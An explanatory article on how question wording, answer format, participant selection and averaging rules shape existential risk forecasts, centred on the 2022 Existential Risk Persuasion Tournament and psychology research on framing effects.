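# How question framing, timing and repetition change existential risk forecasts

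## How existential risk forecasts are collected

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a probability, so researchers rely on people's judgement. Some publish their own estimates. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about one in six. Other researchers survey specialists or run forecasting tournaments, in which participants assign probabilities to future events and compete on accuracy. Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining a probability from a person, including the question, the answer format, the instructions and any rewards.

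The largest exercise of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. One run of the tournament doesn't show whether another team would get the same figure.

People already use existential risk forecasts in other research. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treated the XPT's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, while warning that they might still be wrong. Clancy's results depended heavily on which group's forecasts the calculation used.

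### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

In the XPT, extinction means that the human population falls below 5,000, and catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, or roughly 800 million of the eight billion people alive in 2022. Extinction by 2100 would have to include a catastrophe, because even if 10% of people died in every five-year period and no children were born, about a fifth of the 2022 population would still be alive in 2100. A forecaster who answers consistently therefore gives extinction by 2100 a probability no higher than that of catastrophe by 2100.

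An existential catastrophe is extinction or any comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This includes permanent disempowerment, in which people lose control of their future, even if nobody dies. A war that kills a billion people need not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuild. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, points out that Ord's definition is broader than the XPT's and that his deadline is 2120. Ord's 10% for AI and the AI experts' 3% are therefore answers to different questions. Everyday usage is looser, and even some specialists use "existential catastrophe" for all three outcomes.

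### Why nobody can score the forecasts in time

Forecasters of elections or commodity prices find out within months how accurate they were. Organisers can then score them with, for example, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Over many questions, the scores separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

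This doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because the deadline is decades away and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if the event happened. Rarity is also a problem, because even after a 78-year wait, survival would barely help distinguish between low forecasts. Suppose humanity survives AI until 2100. A forecaster who said 3% gets a Brier score of 0.0009, and one who said 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, gets about 0.00001, a negligible difference on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer who started out thinking the two figures equally likely to be right should shift from 50% to only 50.7% in favour of the lower one, because survival has a probability of 97% on one figure and 99.62% on the other.

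Three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The XPT did include short-run questions. Outcomes are now known for 38 of 172 (a count that presumably treats each deadline as a separate question), but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The next batch resolves in 2030.

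Existential risk forecasts cannot yet be checked against outcomes, so repeatability is one of the few tests available. If two competent teams ask the same question and get very different numbers, at least one is a poor estimate. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the numbers are right, since both teams could have made the same error.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for a grant. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at the institute, and Tetlock is a psychologist known for research on forecasting. Ord's book had recently come out, COVID-19 had drawn attention to pandemics, and they could find no systematic survey that covered all the main risks together. In its *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Tetlock's research team told prospective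 participants that they would compete both on accuracy and on how persuasive their reasons were.

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's text reverses these numbers, but Hadshar's own table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if there were only 80. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute, also gives 89 superforecasters and notes that all of them completed a survey before the tournament.

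A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The institute found its superforecasters with the help of Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. Some had earned the label in a 2015 study and others by finishing near the top of the company's later tournaments. The institute chose domain experts for their specialist knowledge of a risk, whatever their forecasting record. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives the fullest account of how the team chose the experts. The team wrote to university departments, laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Research assistants then judged which applicants were experts and in which fields. The team aimed to recruit experts in proportion to the number of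 questions on each topic, so AI experts outnumbered climate experts.

Karger calls the result a convenience sample. Of the 14 experts on biological risk, eight were graduate students. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard existential risk as a top priority. Selection probably biased the sample both toward and away from concern about existential risk. Three superforecasters told Karger they were not taking part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, while some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them.

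Participants moved through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams, and its members made their final updates.

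Every participant had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got 45 randomly selected shorter-run questions and could answer more. At every stage the organisers asked for written reasons as well as numbers, and participants wrote more than five million words. The quality was uneven. One participant later recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and thinking that many other people's notes looked hasty. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few participants changed their minds over the four months.

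The tournament's organisers collected the headline forecasts about pathogens differently from the rest. They worried that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about extinction and catastrophe from disease only in surveys before and after the tournament, with no debate or written reasons. Only seven of the 14 biological-risk experts completed the later survey.

For short-run questions, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most, on average, by reporting what they really believe. They also gave cash prizes to the participants whose explanations were voted most helpful by their teammates. Neither method could reward a good forecast about 2100, so for those questions the organisers asked for three numbers: the participant's own belief, a prediction of what the superforecasters would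 say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. They paid for accuracy on the two predictions, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

The published medians are based on participants' own beliefs, for which they were not paid. Hadshar lists incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys, and they may well have encouraged people to think harder. But for the long-run questions, payment depended on a different answer from the one used in the published medians.

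The institute summarised each group by its median, the middle answer when all the answers stand in order of size. Suppose five people say 0.01%, 0.1%, 3%, 10% and 60%. The mean is 14.6%, and the person at 60% is responsible for most of it, while the median is 3%. Medians suit a subject in which a few people give enormous answers, at the price of hiding how far apart the people are. These are the main final-stage medians for 2100:

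| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The figures in the expert column come from two different groups. The 20% and 6%, which also appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, are medians across experts of every kind. The 12% and 3% come only from AI experts, 30 for catastrophe and 29 for extinction.

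Disagreements can look small in percentage points but large as ratios. On extinction from AI, the two groups' forecasts are less than three percentage points apart, yet one is about eight times the other. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that ratios matter more to someone who multiplies a probability by the size of a loss, while percentage points matter more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed ceiling. The same choice comes up when comparing two tournaments, since a drop from 3% to 2% can be described as one percentage point or as a third of the risk.

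### Why a second tournament might give another number

If a new team repeated the exercise and its AI experts gave a higher median of 6%, the increase could have several causes. The team may have asked a different question or different people, the answers may have varied at random, or experts may really have become more worried. Usually several of these happen together, and the two medians alone cannot show how much each contributed.

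Changing a question's wording, deadline, definition of the outcome or answer format can change the forecast. Some changes alter what the forecaster has to predict, so the answer should change too. A difference between answers to two logically equivalent versions is called a framing effect. Karger says the XPT team took the standard approach to asking for low probabilities and would like to improve on it, partly because members of the public gave vastly lower answers when the team changed the format and showed them examples of rare events. To isolate the effect of the question, researchers run randomised experiments in which they split one group of people in half at random, give each half a different version on the same day, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, the halves should differ in opinion only by chance.

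A median forecast can depend on whose answers are counted, even when the question and the answers stay the same. After the XPT, some participants filled in a final survey, and Hadshar recalculated the medians using only those people's tournament forecasts. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% instead of 3% for the 21 AI experts in this group, and 0.225% instead of 0.38% for the 78 superforecasters. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out of the tournament. Karger is not too worried about how this affected the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their minds and those who left probably would not have either. But Hadshar's results suggest that who remains can affect the median even when nobody changes their forecast.

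The mix of participants also affects many results at once. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates of AI risk tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risks too. A team that happened to recruit more of these people would therefore probably get higher medians for all these risks, which could look like a general rise in pessimism. Asking new groups the same question shows how much results vary between samples, but if the surveys are years apart, opinion may also have changed.

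Forecasts also vary at random. Someone who thinks the risk is "a few per cent" might write 2% on Monday and 5% on Thursday without having learned anything in between. With 29 answers, the median is the fifteenth in order, so a few such changes near the middle can shift it. Researchers can measure this noise by asking the same people the identical question twice, close enough together that little has happened in the world. The degree to which the two sets of answers agree is called test-retest reliability.

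The remaining possibility, and the one most readers want to know about, is that opinions really changed. Much has happened that could change them. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the XPT's forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022. To detect a real change, researchers can ask the same people the same question over a longer period, or check whether dated forecasts moved soon after a major event and stayed at the new level.

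## Why equivalent questions can produce different probabilities

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people give different probabilities to the same event when a question describes it differently. Most of their experiments concern ordinary matters such as illness, share prices and the weather, so applying the results to human extinction requires some extrapolation. But the experiments suggest specific reasons why changing only the question might change a forecast, and often in which direction.

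### Listing the ways an event could happen

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of one event can therefore get different probabilities. A description brings some evidence to mind. The strength of that evidence is the description's support, s, and the probability that a person gives to A rather than B is:

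P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If "extinction by 2100" has a support of 2 and "survival" has a support of 98, a person asked about extinction says 2%. If they are asked about survival instead, they say 98%, so the two answers add up to 100%.

Equivalent questions can produce different probabilities when one describes the event in more detail. "Natural causes" covers cancer, heart attacks and every other disease, but people who read the phrase think of only some of them. Naming the components, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, increases the support for the event and so the probability people give it. In one experiment, participants judged that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other participants gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. When people give the whole a lower probability than the total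 for its parts, psychologists call it subadditivity.

Medical training doesn't prevent people from judging the same set of possibilities more likely when more of them are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford and asked how likely various diagnoses were. Half the doctors, chosen at random, saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which they gave an average probability of 50%. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Those three conditions and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list, but together they got 69%. The two diagnoses on both lists fell by a total of 19 points, with gastroenteritis falling from 31% to 16%.

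Forgetting can't fully explain the result, though the longer list may have reminded the doctors of illnesses they had overlooked. The same team told 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each of them for the probability of only one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living for between one and ten years, or living longer. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% rather than 100%. The physicians already knew that a patient might live or die, so drawing attention to one possibility seems to be enough to inflate its estimated probability.

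To test whether people simply overestimate whatever a researcher asks about, the team asked half of 149 medical students for the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and the other half for the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%, as support theory predicts for a question with only two possible outcomes. This result is not a reliable guide to very small probabilities, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the total ran from 94% to 104%. An error of a few points hardly matters for a risk of 21%, but it would be larger than an entire extinction forecast of 1%.

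An invented example shows how unpacking could change an extinction forecast. The forecaster above gives extinction 2%. The organisers then replace "extinction" with five named causes and "other". The forecaster's support is 1 for AI, 0.8 for engineered pathogens, 0.5 for nuclear war, 0.3 for climate change, 0.1 for an asteroid and 0.5 for anything else, which adds up to 3.2. If the support for survival is still 98, the forecast becomes 3.2 / 101.2, or about 3.2%. It has risen by more than half, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the risks. Listing ways that humanity might survive would have the opposite effect, because it would increase the support for survival.

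Subadditivity is hard to spot in published tables of medians because the medians for the separate causes may not add up to the median for the total, even if every forecaster is consistent. Averages from consistent forecasters do add up, so the physicians' 164% is good evidence of inconsistency.

### Dividing the possibilities into categories

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start, using a diagram with a branch for each cause. When the researchers removed some branches, people should have moved all of the probability from those branches to "all other causes". They moved only part of it and spread the rest over the remaining branches. The usual explanation was that people forget causes the diagram doesn't show.

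Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that forgetting and the other standard explanations could not fully account for such results. They suggested that people start by giving each category an equal share (20% each for five categories), then adjust too little for what they know. Answers therefore depend on how the organisers divide the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

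Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research*, report an experiment that counts against part of support theory. Participants judged the probability that a school other than Wharton would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in the question didn't raise that probability, but asking for a separate probability for each school raised the total. If extinction questions work the same way, mentioning five familiar causes in the text may change little, while asking for a number for each cause could raise the total considerably.

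Even specialists in eliciting probabilities are influenced by how a form divides the possible answers. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society how likely it was that the society's membership in five years would fall within each of several ranges. For one group, "more than 1,000" was one of five ranges, and its median probability was 12%. For the other, the form divided everything above 1,000 into four ranges, and the median total probability for those four was 27%.

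The way possible answers are divided into ranges affects forecasts less when people know the subject. In one experiment, business students estimated where two stock indices would stand at the end of the year. The forms had four ranges, and either one or three of them covered values up to 4,000. For the Jakarta index, about which the students knew almost nothing, the median probability of a value up to 4,000 was 25% with one range and 75% with three, exactly what equal probabilities for all four ranges would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%.

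A simple model fits these numbers. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a judged probability is a weighted mixture of the person's support for an event and an equal-shares starting point:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × equal share

Here w is the weight on the equal share. The Decision Analysis Society's medians imply a weight of about 25% and an underlying belief of about 9%. The NASDAQ medians imply a weight of 50% and a belief of 25%. For Jakarta, the weight is 100%, so the students' beliefs can't be inferred from their answers. These rough calculations from group medians give an idea of how much expertise matters.

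Wording can have the same effect without any list of categories. In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich asked students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. The median answer was 30%. When they asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, the median was 15%. The first wording suggests a starting point of one half, because Sunday either will be the hottest day or won't. The second suggests one seventh, because any of the seven days could have the highest temperature.

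*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four studies from the 2003 paper with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the original findings, but with weaker effects. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) mentions eleven effects and describes ten: one was consistent with the original, seven were smaller and two were indistinguishable from zero. The older experiments are therefore more reliable on the direction of the bias than on its size.

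### Numbers that appear in the question

People who have just considered a number tend to give an estimate too close to it, an effect called anchoring. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number was obviously irrelevant to the question.

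Anchoring can affect risk estimates as well as answers to trivia questions. *Anchoring effect*, a review of the research, includes a 1989 study by Plous in which anchors changed people's estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. One theory is that people adjust away from the anchor step by step and stop too soon. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) presents evidence that people also avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one of its experiments, participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a small distance of the anchor than after considering a larger distance.

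An existential risk survey can contain unintended anchors, such as a sample answer in the instructions or a well-known estimate in the introduction. Participants' earlier answers can also act as anchors. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, studied surveys that experts complete online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. In their model, each answer is a mixture of the expert's real belief, a pull towards giving every option the same probability, and two anchors from earlier answers. On this account, someone who has just given 1% for extinction by 2050 might add a little to that to get a figure for 2100, and might have given a different figure if the question about 2100 had come first.

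Anchoring also complicates attempts to improve the questions. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) proposed giving forecasters a familiar comparison, such as the risk of being struck by lightning, and asking whether the risk in question was higher or lower. This could help people who have no feel for the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%. But psychologists use the same kind of question to produce anchoring in experiments. If forecasts fall after people are shown a very rare event, those people may understand the scale better, or they may just have moved towards that event's probability. Organisers could test for anchoring by giving different groups different comparisons. If the groups shown rarer events give lower forecasts, anchoring is at least part of the explanation.

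### Why small probabilities are the hard case

People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible until somebody asks about it, and then give it too much weight. Karger and colleagues call this a "Heisenberg effect", after the principle in physics that measuring a particle disturbs it. If they are right, it may be impossible to measure accurately what people ordinarily believe about extinction, because asking the question changes the belief.

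Their evidence for this is indirect. They cite Kahneman and Tversky's work on prospect theory, which began in 1979 with choices between gambles. Participants in those experiments knew the odds and still either acted as though small probabilities were larger or ignored them. That is different from misjudging how likely an event is, though the same people may well do both.

Another reason to expect overestimates is that probabilities can't go below zero. Someone whose considered view is 0.01% can err downwards by at most 0.01 percentage points, but can easily err upwards by a whole point. Even careless mistakes therefore tend to raise a group's average.

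A slight pull towards equal shares has a similar effect. If a person believes the risk of extinction is 0.1% but gives 1% weight to the 50% that a yes-or-no question suggests, their answer will be about 0.6%, six times their belief. The same weight would change a belief of 40% to only 40.1%. Forecasters evidently resist most of this pull. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%, which implies a weight of at most 0.76% on an even split, even if they believed the risk was zero. But for someone who believes the risk is close to zero, a weight that small could account for most of the answer.

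The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris want to test whether good forecasters can tell a probability of 0.001% from one a thousand times smaller, 0.000001%. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't, society should treat the smaller figure as though it were the larger. The proposed tests would check whether top forecasters contradict themselves, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. In a comment on the plan, Stan Pinsent argued that most errors are probably overestimates, because people rarely think about anything less likely than 0.001% and so give that figure when they should say 0.000001%. Pinsent also suggested letting people answer in the form "1 in X", since percentages may be an unnatural way to think about such small numbers.

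### Which version is closer to the truth

An organiser can use support theory and partition dependence to predict that a longer list of causes will raise a forecast of extinction, but not to determine whether the 2% or the 3.2% in the invented example is the better estimate. The longer list may have reminded forecasters of causes they had overlooked, or it may have led them to exaggerate the risk by drawing their attention to each cause in turn.

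Researchers can sometimes use records of past outcomes to check whether unpacking a question makes estimates more or less accurate. All four groups of physicians in Tel Aviv gave higher figures than the medical literature reported, so they erred towards exaggeration. But Redelmeier and colleagues also recommended unpacking as a remedy, because doctors who consider the alternatives in detail may become less overconfident about their favoured diagnosis. There are no records of human extinctions to show whether unpacking makes extinction forecasts more or less accurate.

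Splitting a question can also lower the answer. Vasco Grilo, another reader who commented on the institute's plans, suggested dividing extinction questions into several parts and guessed that this would give much lower estimates. This is plausible if the parts are stages that must all happen. A person might give 5% for a whole scenario but 30% for each of its four stages, given the stages before it, and multiplying the four stage probabilities gives 0.8%. An organiser can therefore push a forecast up by dividing the event into alternative causes, whose probabilities are added, or down by dividing it into successive stages, whose probabilities are multiplied.

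Checking answers for consistency can reveal a conflict without showing which answer to change. Karger and colleagues recommend exercises that teach forecasters not to give a set of outcomes less probability than its separate parts. Pinsent proposes showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. But someone who has given 2% for extinction and a total of 3.2% for its causes can become consistent by raising the first figure or by lowering the others, and the two corrections produce different estimates of the risk.

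### How the averaging rule changes the result

The same individual answers can produce different group forecasts, depending on how the organisers combine them. If 90 people say 0.01% and ten say 10%, the mean is about 1% but the median is 0.01%.

Some researchers use the geometric mean of odds instead. They convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the 100 odds together, take the hundredth root and convert the result back into a probability. In this example it comes to 0.02%. The table shows what happens as more of the 100 people say 10% and the others still say 0.01%:

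| People who say 10% | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 2.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 49 | 4.91% | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| 51 | 5.10% | 10% | 0.36% |

The median stays among the low answers until the high answers become a majority, and then it rises a thousandfold. In a group with two large, opposed camps, recruiting slightly more people from one of them could therefore shift the median from the low answers to the high ones, or the reverse.

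The rules also respond differently to changes in individual answers. If the ten worried people in the original example raise their answers from 10% to 50%, the mean rises fivefold to 5%, the median stays the same, and the geometric mean of odds rises by only about a quarter. If the other 90 lower theirs from 0.01% to 0.001%, the mean hardly changes, while the median falls tenfold and the geometric mean of odds about eightfold. A question format that encourages people to write smaller numbers could therefore sharply lower a published median while barely changing the mean.

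The best rule for combining forecasts depends on what the reader wants to know. The median describes a typical participant. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks each participant is equally likely to have the right probability, since a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 10% is enough to put the overall risk at about 1%. The geometric mean of odds takes into account how many times larger one forecast is than another, which suits very small probabilities, but a single answer of exactly 0% makes the whole result zero, whatever the other participants say. Organisers therefore have to replace zeros with some small number, and the result depends partly on the number they choose.

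## Experiments that change only the answer format

A forecaster can write the same belief as 5%, "1 in 20" or "5 in 100", and the choice should make no difference. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction in two formats, the median answers differed by a factor of 750,000. The institute changed more than the format, and it tried the new form only on the public, but critics have cited the result as proof that extinction forecasts depend on how the organisers ask for them.

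### The public survey alongside the XPT

To compare the tournament's forecasters with ordinary people, the institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and asked them for percentages on the same existential risks. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the similarity made the team wonder whether it had learned anything by asking superforecasters and experts.

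The institute then went back to the same people with a different form. It showed them ten events of known probability, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in a value for X, so that each risk had a "1-in-X" chance of happening. These were the medians:

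| Outcome by 2100 | Percentage form | "1 in X" form with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause (15 million divided by 20) and 600,000 for extinction from AI (30 million divided by 50). Both factors are somewhat under a million, which is why people often describe the drop as "six orders of magnitude". Answers about catastrophe also fell substantially.

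At least half of the people who filled in the second form thought humanity was less likely to go extinct by 2100 than a random newborn is to become president. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives, while a 1 in 15 million chance means an expected loss of about 530.

### What the survey cannot separate

The second form changed the scale from percentages to "1 in X" and also added examples. To separate the two effects, the institute needed two more groups, one answering in percentages after seeing the examples and one answering "1 in X" without them. If the examples caused the whole drop, the first of these groups would also have given very low percentages. If the scale caused it, the second group would have given very large values of X.

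Another problem is that everyone answered in percentages first, and the institute didn't assign people to formats at random. A person who gets the same question again, this time after a list of very rare events, may reasonably infer that the organisers thought the first answer was too high. Some people may also have skipped the second survey, but that seems unlikely to explain a 750,000-fold change in the median.

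Readers of the results disagreed about whether the scale or the examples mattered more. One thought the examples did, because so many of them were rare events, and offered a small bet on it. Another expected the drop to persist even with very few examples, because people see "1 in X" odds when reading about lotteries and percentages when reading about elections. This reader felt that 0.1% was a low estimate of extinction risk but that "1 in a thousand" was a high one.

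The reader who offered the bet also proposed a test. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for a newborn becoming president. The other would see "1 in X" with much more common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the group with the rare events gave tiny answers, the examples would be the cause of those answers.

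In a later survey of the public, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have been trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, the organisers had in effect chosen these people's answers by choosing the list. This suggests that the examples affect at least some people's answers, but doesn't show how much the scale adds.

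People who want to say "very low" can also end up with a high number when they answer in percentages. Karger gave the example of a podcast interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Karger recalled that Khan said she was optimistic about whether AI would cause human extinction, and then put the chance at "maybe like 15%".

Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, in the form "1 in X". Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as roughly correct. The example raised the estimate at least fourteenfold and made it much more accurate. This is only one person answering one question, but the scale can't explain the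 change because it was the same for both answers.

### Why the scale might matter by itself

Most research on percentages and frequencies concerns how people read risks, so applying it to how they state risks requires an inference. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a risk less alarming as a percentage than as a frequency, such as 5 in every 100 people. If so, someone who is only slightly worried should give a lower probability when answering in frequencies, because a lower frequency expresses the same worry. This is consistent with the direction of the institute's result but can hardly explain its size.

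The "1 in X" format also sometimes leads readers to think that 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500, because the denominator is larger. A respondent who made this mistake would write a bigger X to express more concern, and the organisers would record a lower probability. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests giving people the same risk in several formats. An organiser could similarly translate each answer and ask for confirmation: "You wrote 5%. That is 1 in 20. Is this what you meant?"

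Small errors in percentages mostly push tiny estimates up, because the scale stops at zero. Errors in the "1 in X" format can go either way, since a missing zero makes the risk ten times too high and an extra zero makes it ten times too low.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites evidence that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that this tendency can carry over when researchers combine a group's forecasts. The tendency may be weaker when people answer in a format like "1 in 10,000", which doesn't look close to the end of a scale. This format also can't express zero, so organisers wouldn't have to replace zeros before calculating a geometric mean.

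Psychologists found large effects of answer format long before the XPT, in a study that didn't rely on a list of rare events. In *Judged Lethality* (1983), Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked people how deadly various illnesses and accidents were, using four formats that can be converted into one another arithmetically. One format was the number of deaths per 100,000 people affected, and another was the number of survivors for each death. When the researchers converted the answers to death rates, the rate for a single cause was often many times higher in one format than in another.

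For example, suppose people who know only that an illness rarely kills are asked either how many patients die per 100,000 or how many survive for each one who dies. They might write "50" in both cases, because it sounds about right. But 50 deaths per 100,000 patients is a death rate of 0.05%, while 50 survivors for each death is a rate of about 2%, roughly forty times higher. The format determines what probability the number stands for. Extinction forecasts seem especially open to this effect because hardly anyone has practice estimating the probability of extinction.

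Researchers have since tried to give people more room at the low end of the scale. In 2000, Steven Woloshin and colleagues tested a scale with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the part between 0 and 1%, which spreads out probabilities that would otherwise share a single point. In a comment on the plans of the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, Stan Pinsent proposed that forecasters first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

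Both methods make small answers easier to give, but may also encourage them. The experiments on dividing possibilities into categories suggest that people begin by giving every range on a form some weight. If so, adding five ranges below 1 in 1,000 will pull answers down. An organiser could test this by giving a second group fewer of these ranges.

### Whether experts and superforecasters are affected

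The size of the drop surprised the institute's staff, who had thought a lot about framing when they designed the tournament but little about this particular effect. One employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the answer format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts already had considered views, so the format would influence them less. Superforecasters are more fluent in probability, so switching from percentages to odds should confuse them less.

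A critic agreed with both points but replied that they don't establish how much smaller the effect would be. Suppose the new format lowered the superforecasters' median a thousandfold and the AI experts' median ten thousandfold. It would still have affected both groups far less than it affected the public. But the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' would fall from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The experts' median, which was eight times the superforecasters' when both answered in percentages, would now be slightly lower.

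Another weakness of the argument from settled views is that percentages people had already read may have shaped those views. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates. Four were exactly 5%, and the lowest was 0.05%. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others didn't want to go above Ord's 10% because they saw it as the most pessimistic respectable answer. An expert influenced in this way might give the same answer in any format, but only because earlier percentages had already shaped it.

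Skilled forecasters write very small percentages when they think a risk is tiny, so a percentage form evidently doesn't confine them to whole numbers. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes near-term forecasts by AI experts that range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the format doesn't affect their answers, because the public's median percentage for extinction from AI by 2030 was also tiny, at 0.001%, and its median for 2100 still fell 600,000-fold on the new form.

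Evidence from forensic psychologists and psychiatrists supports the critics. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, gave them summaries of real patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians whose answer scale had more options for small probabilities gave lower estimates. Teaching them how to make such judgements didn't remove the effect.

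The clinicians also gave lower estimates in frequencies than in probabilities. Yet they considered a patient with a "10 out of 100" chance of violence more dangerous than one with a "10%" chance, consistent with the research on reading risks. Assessing violent patients was their job, so professional knowledge evidently didn't prevent these effects. However, they had no record of accurate forecasting, and violence by a discharged patient is far more common than the events in the XPT.

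A direct test would randomly assign experts or superforecasters to one of the two formats, but nobody appears to have published one. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute hadn't tried the "1 in X" form with either group, though it might. The institute was running a large experiment on low probabilities at the time, led by forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Participants estimate the frequency of events for which it is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, so that researchers can see which form of question brings people closest to the right figure.

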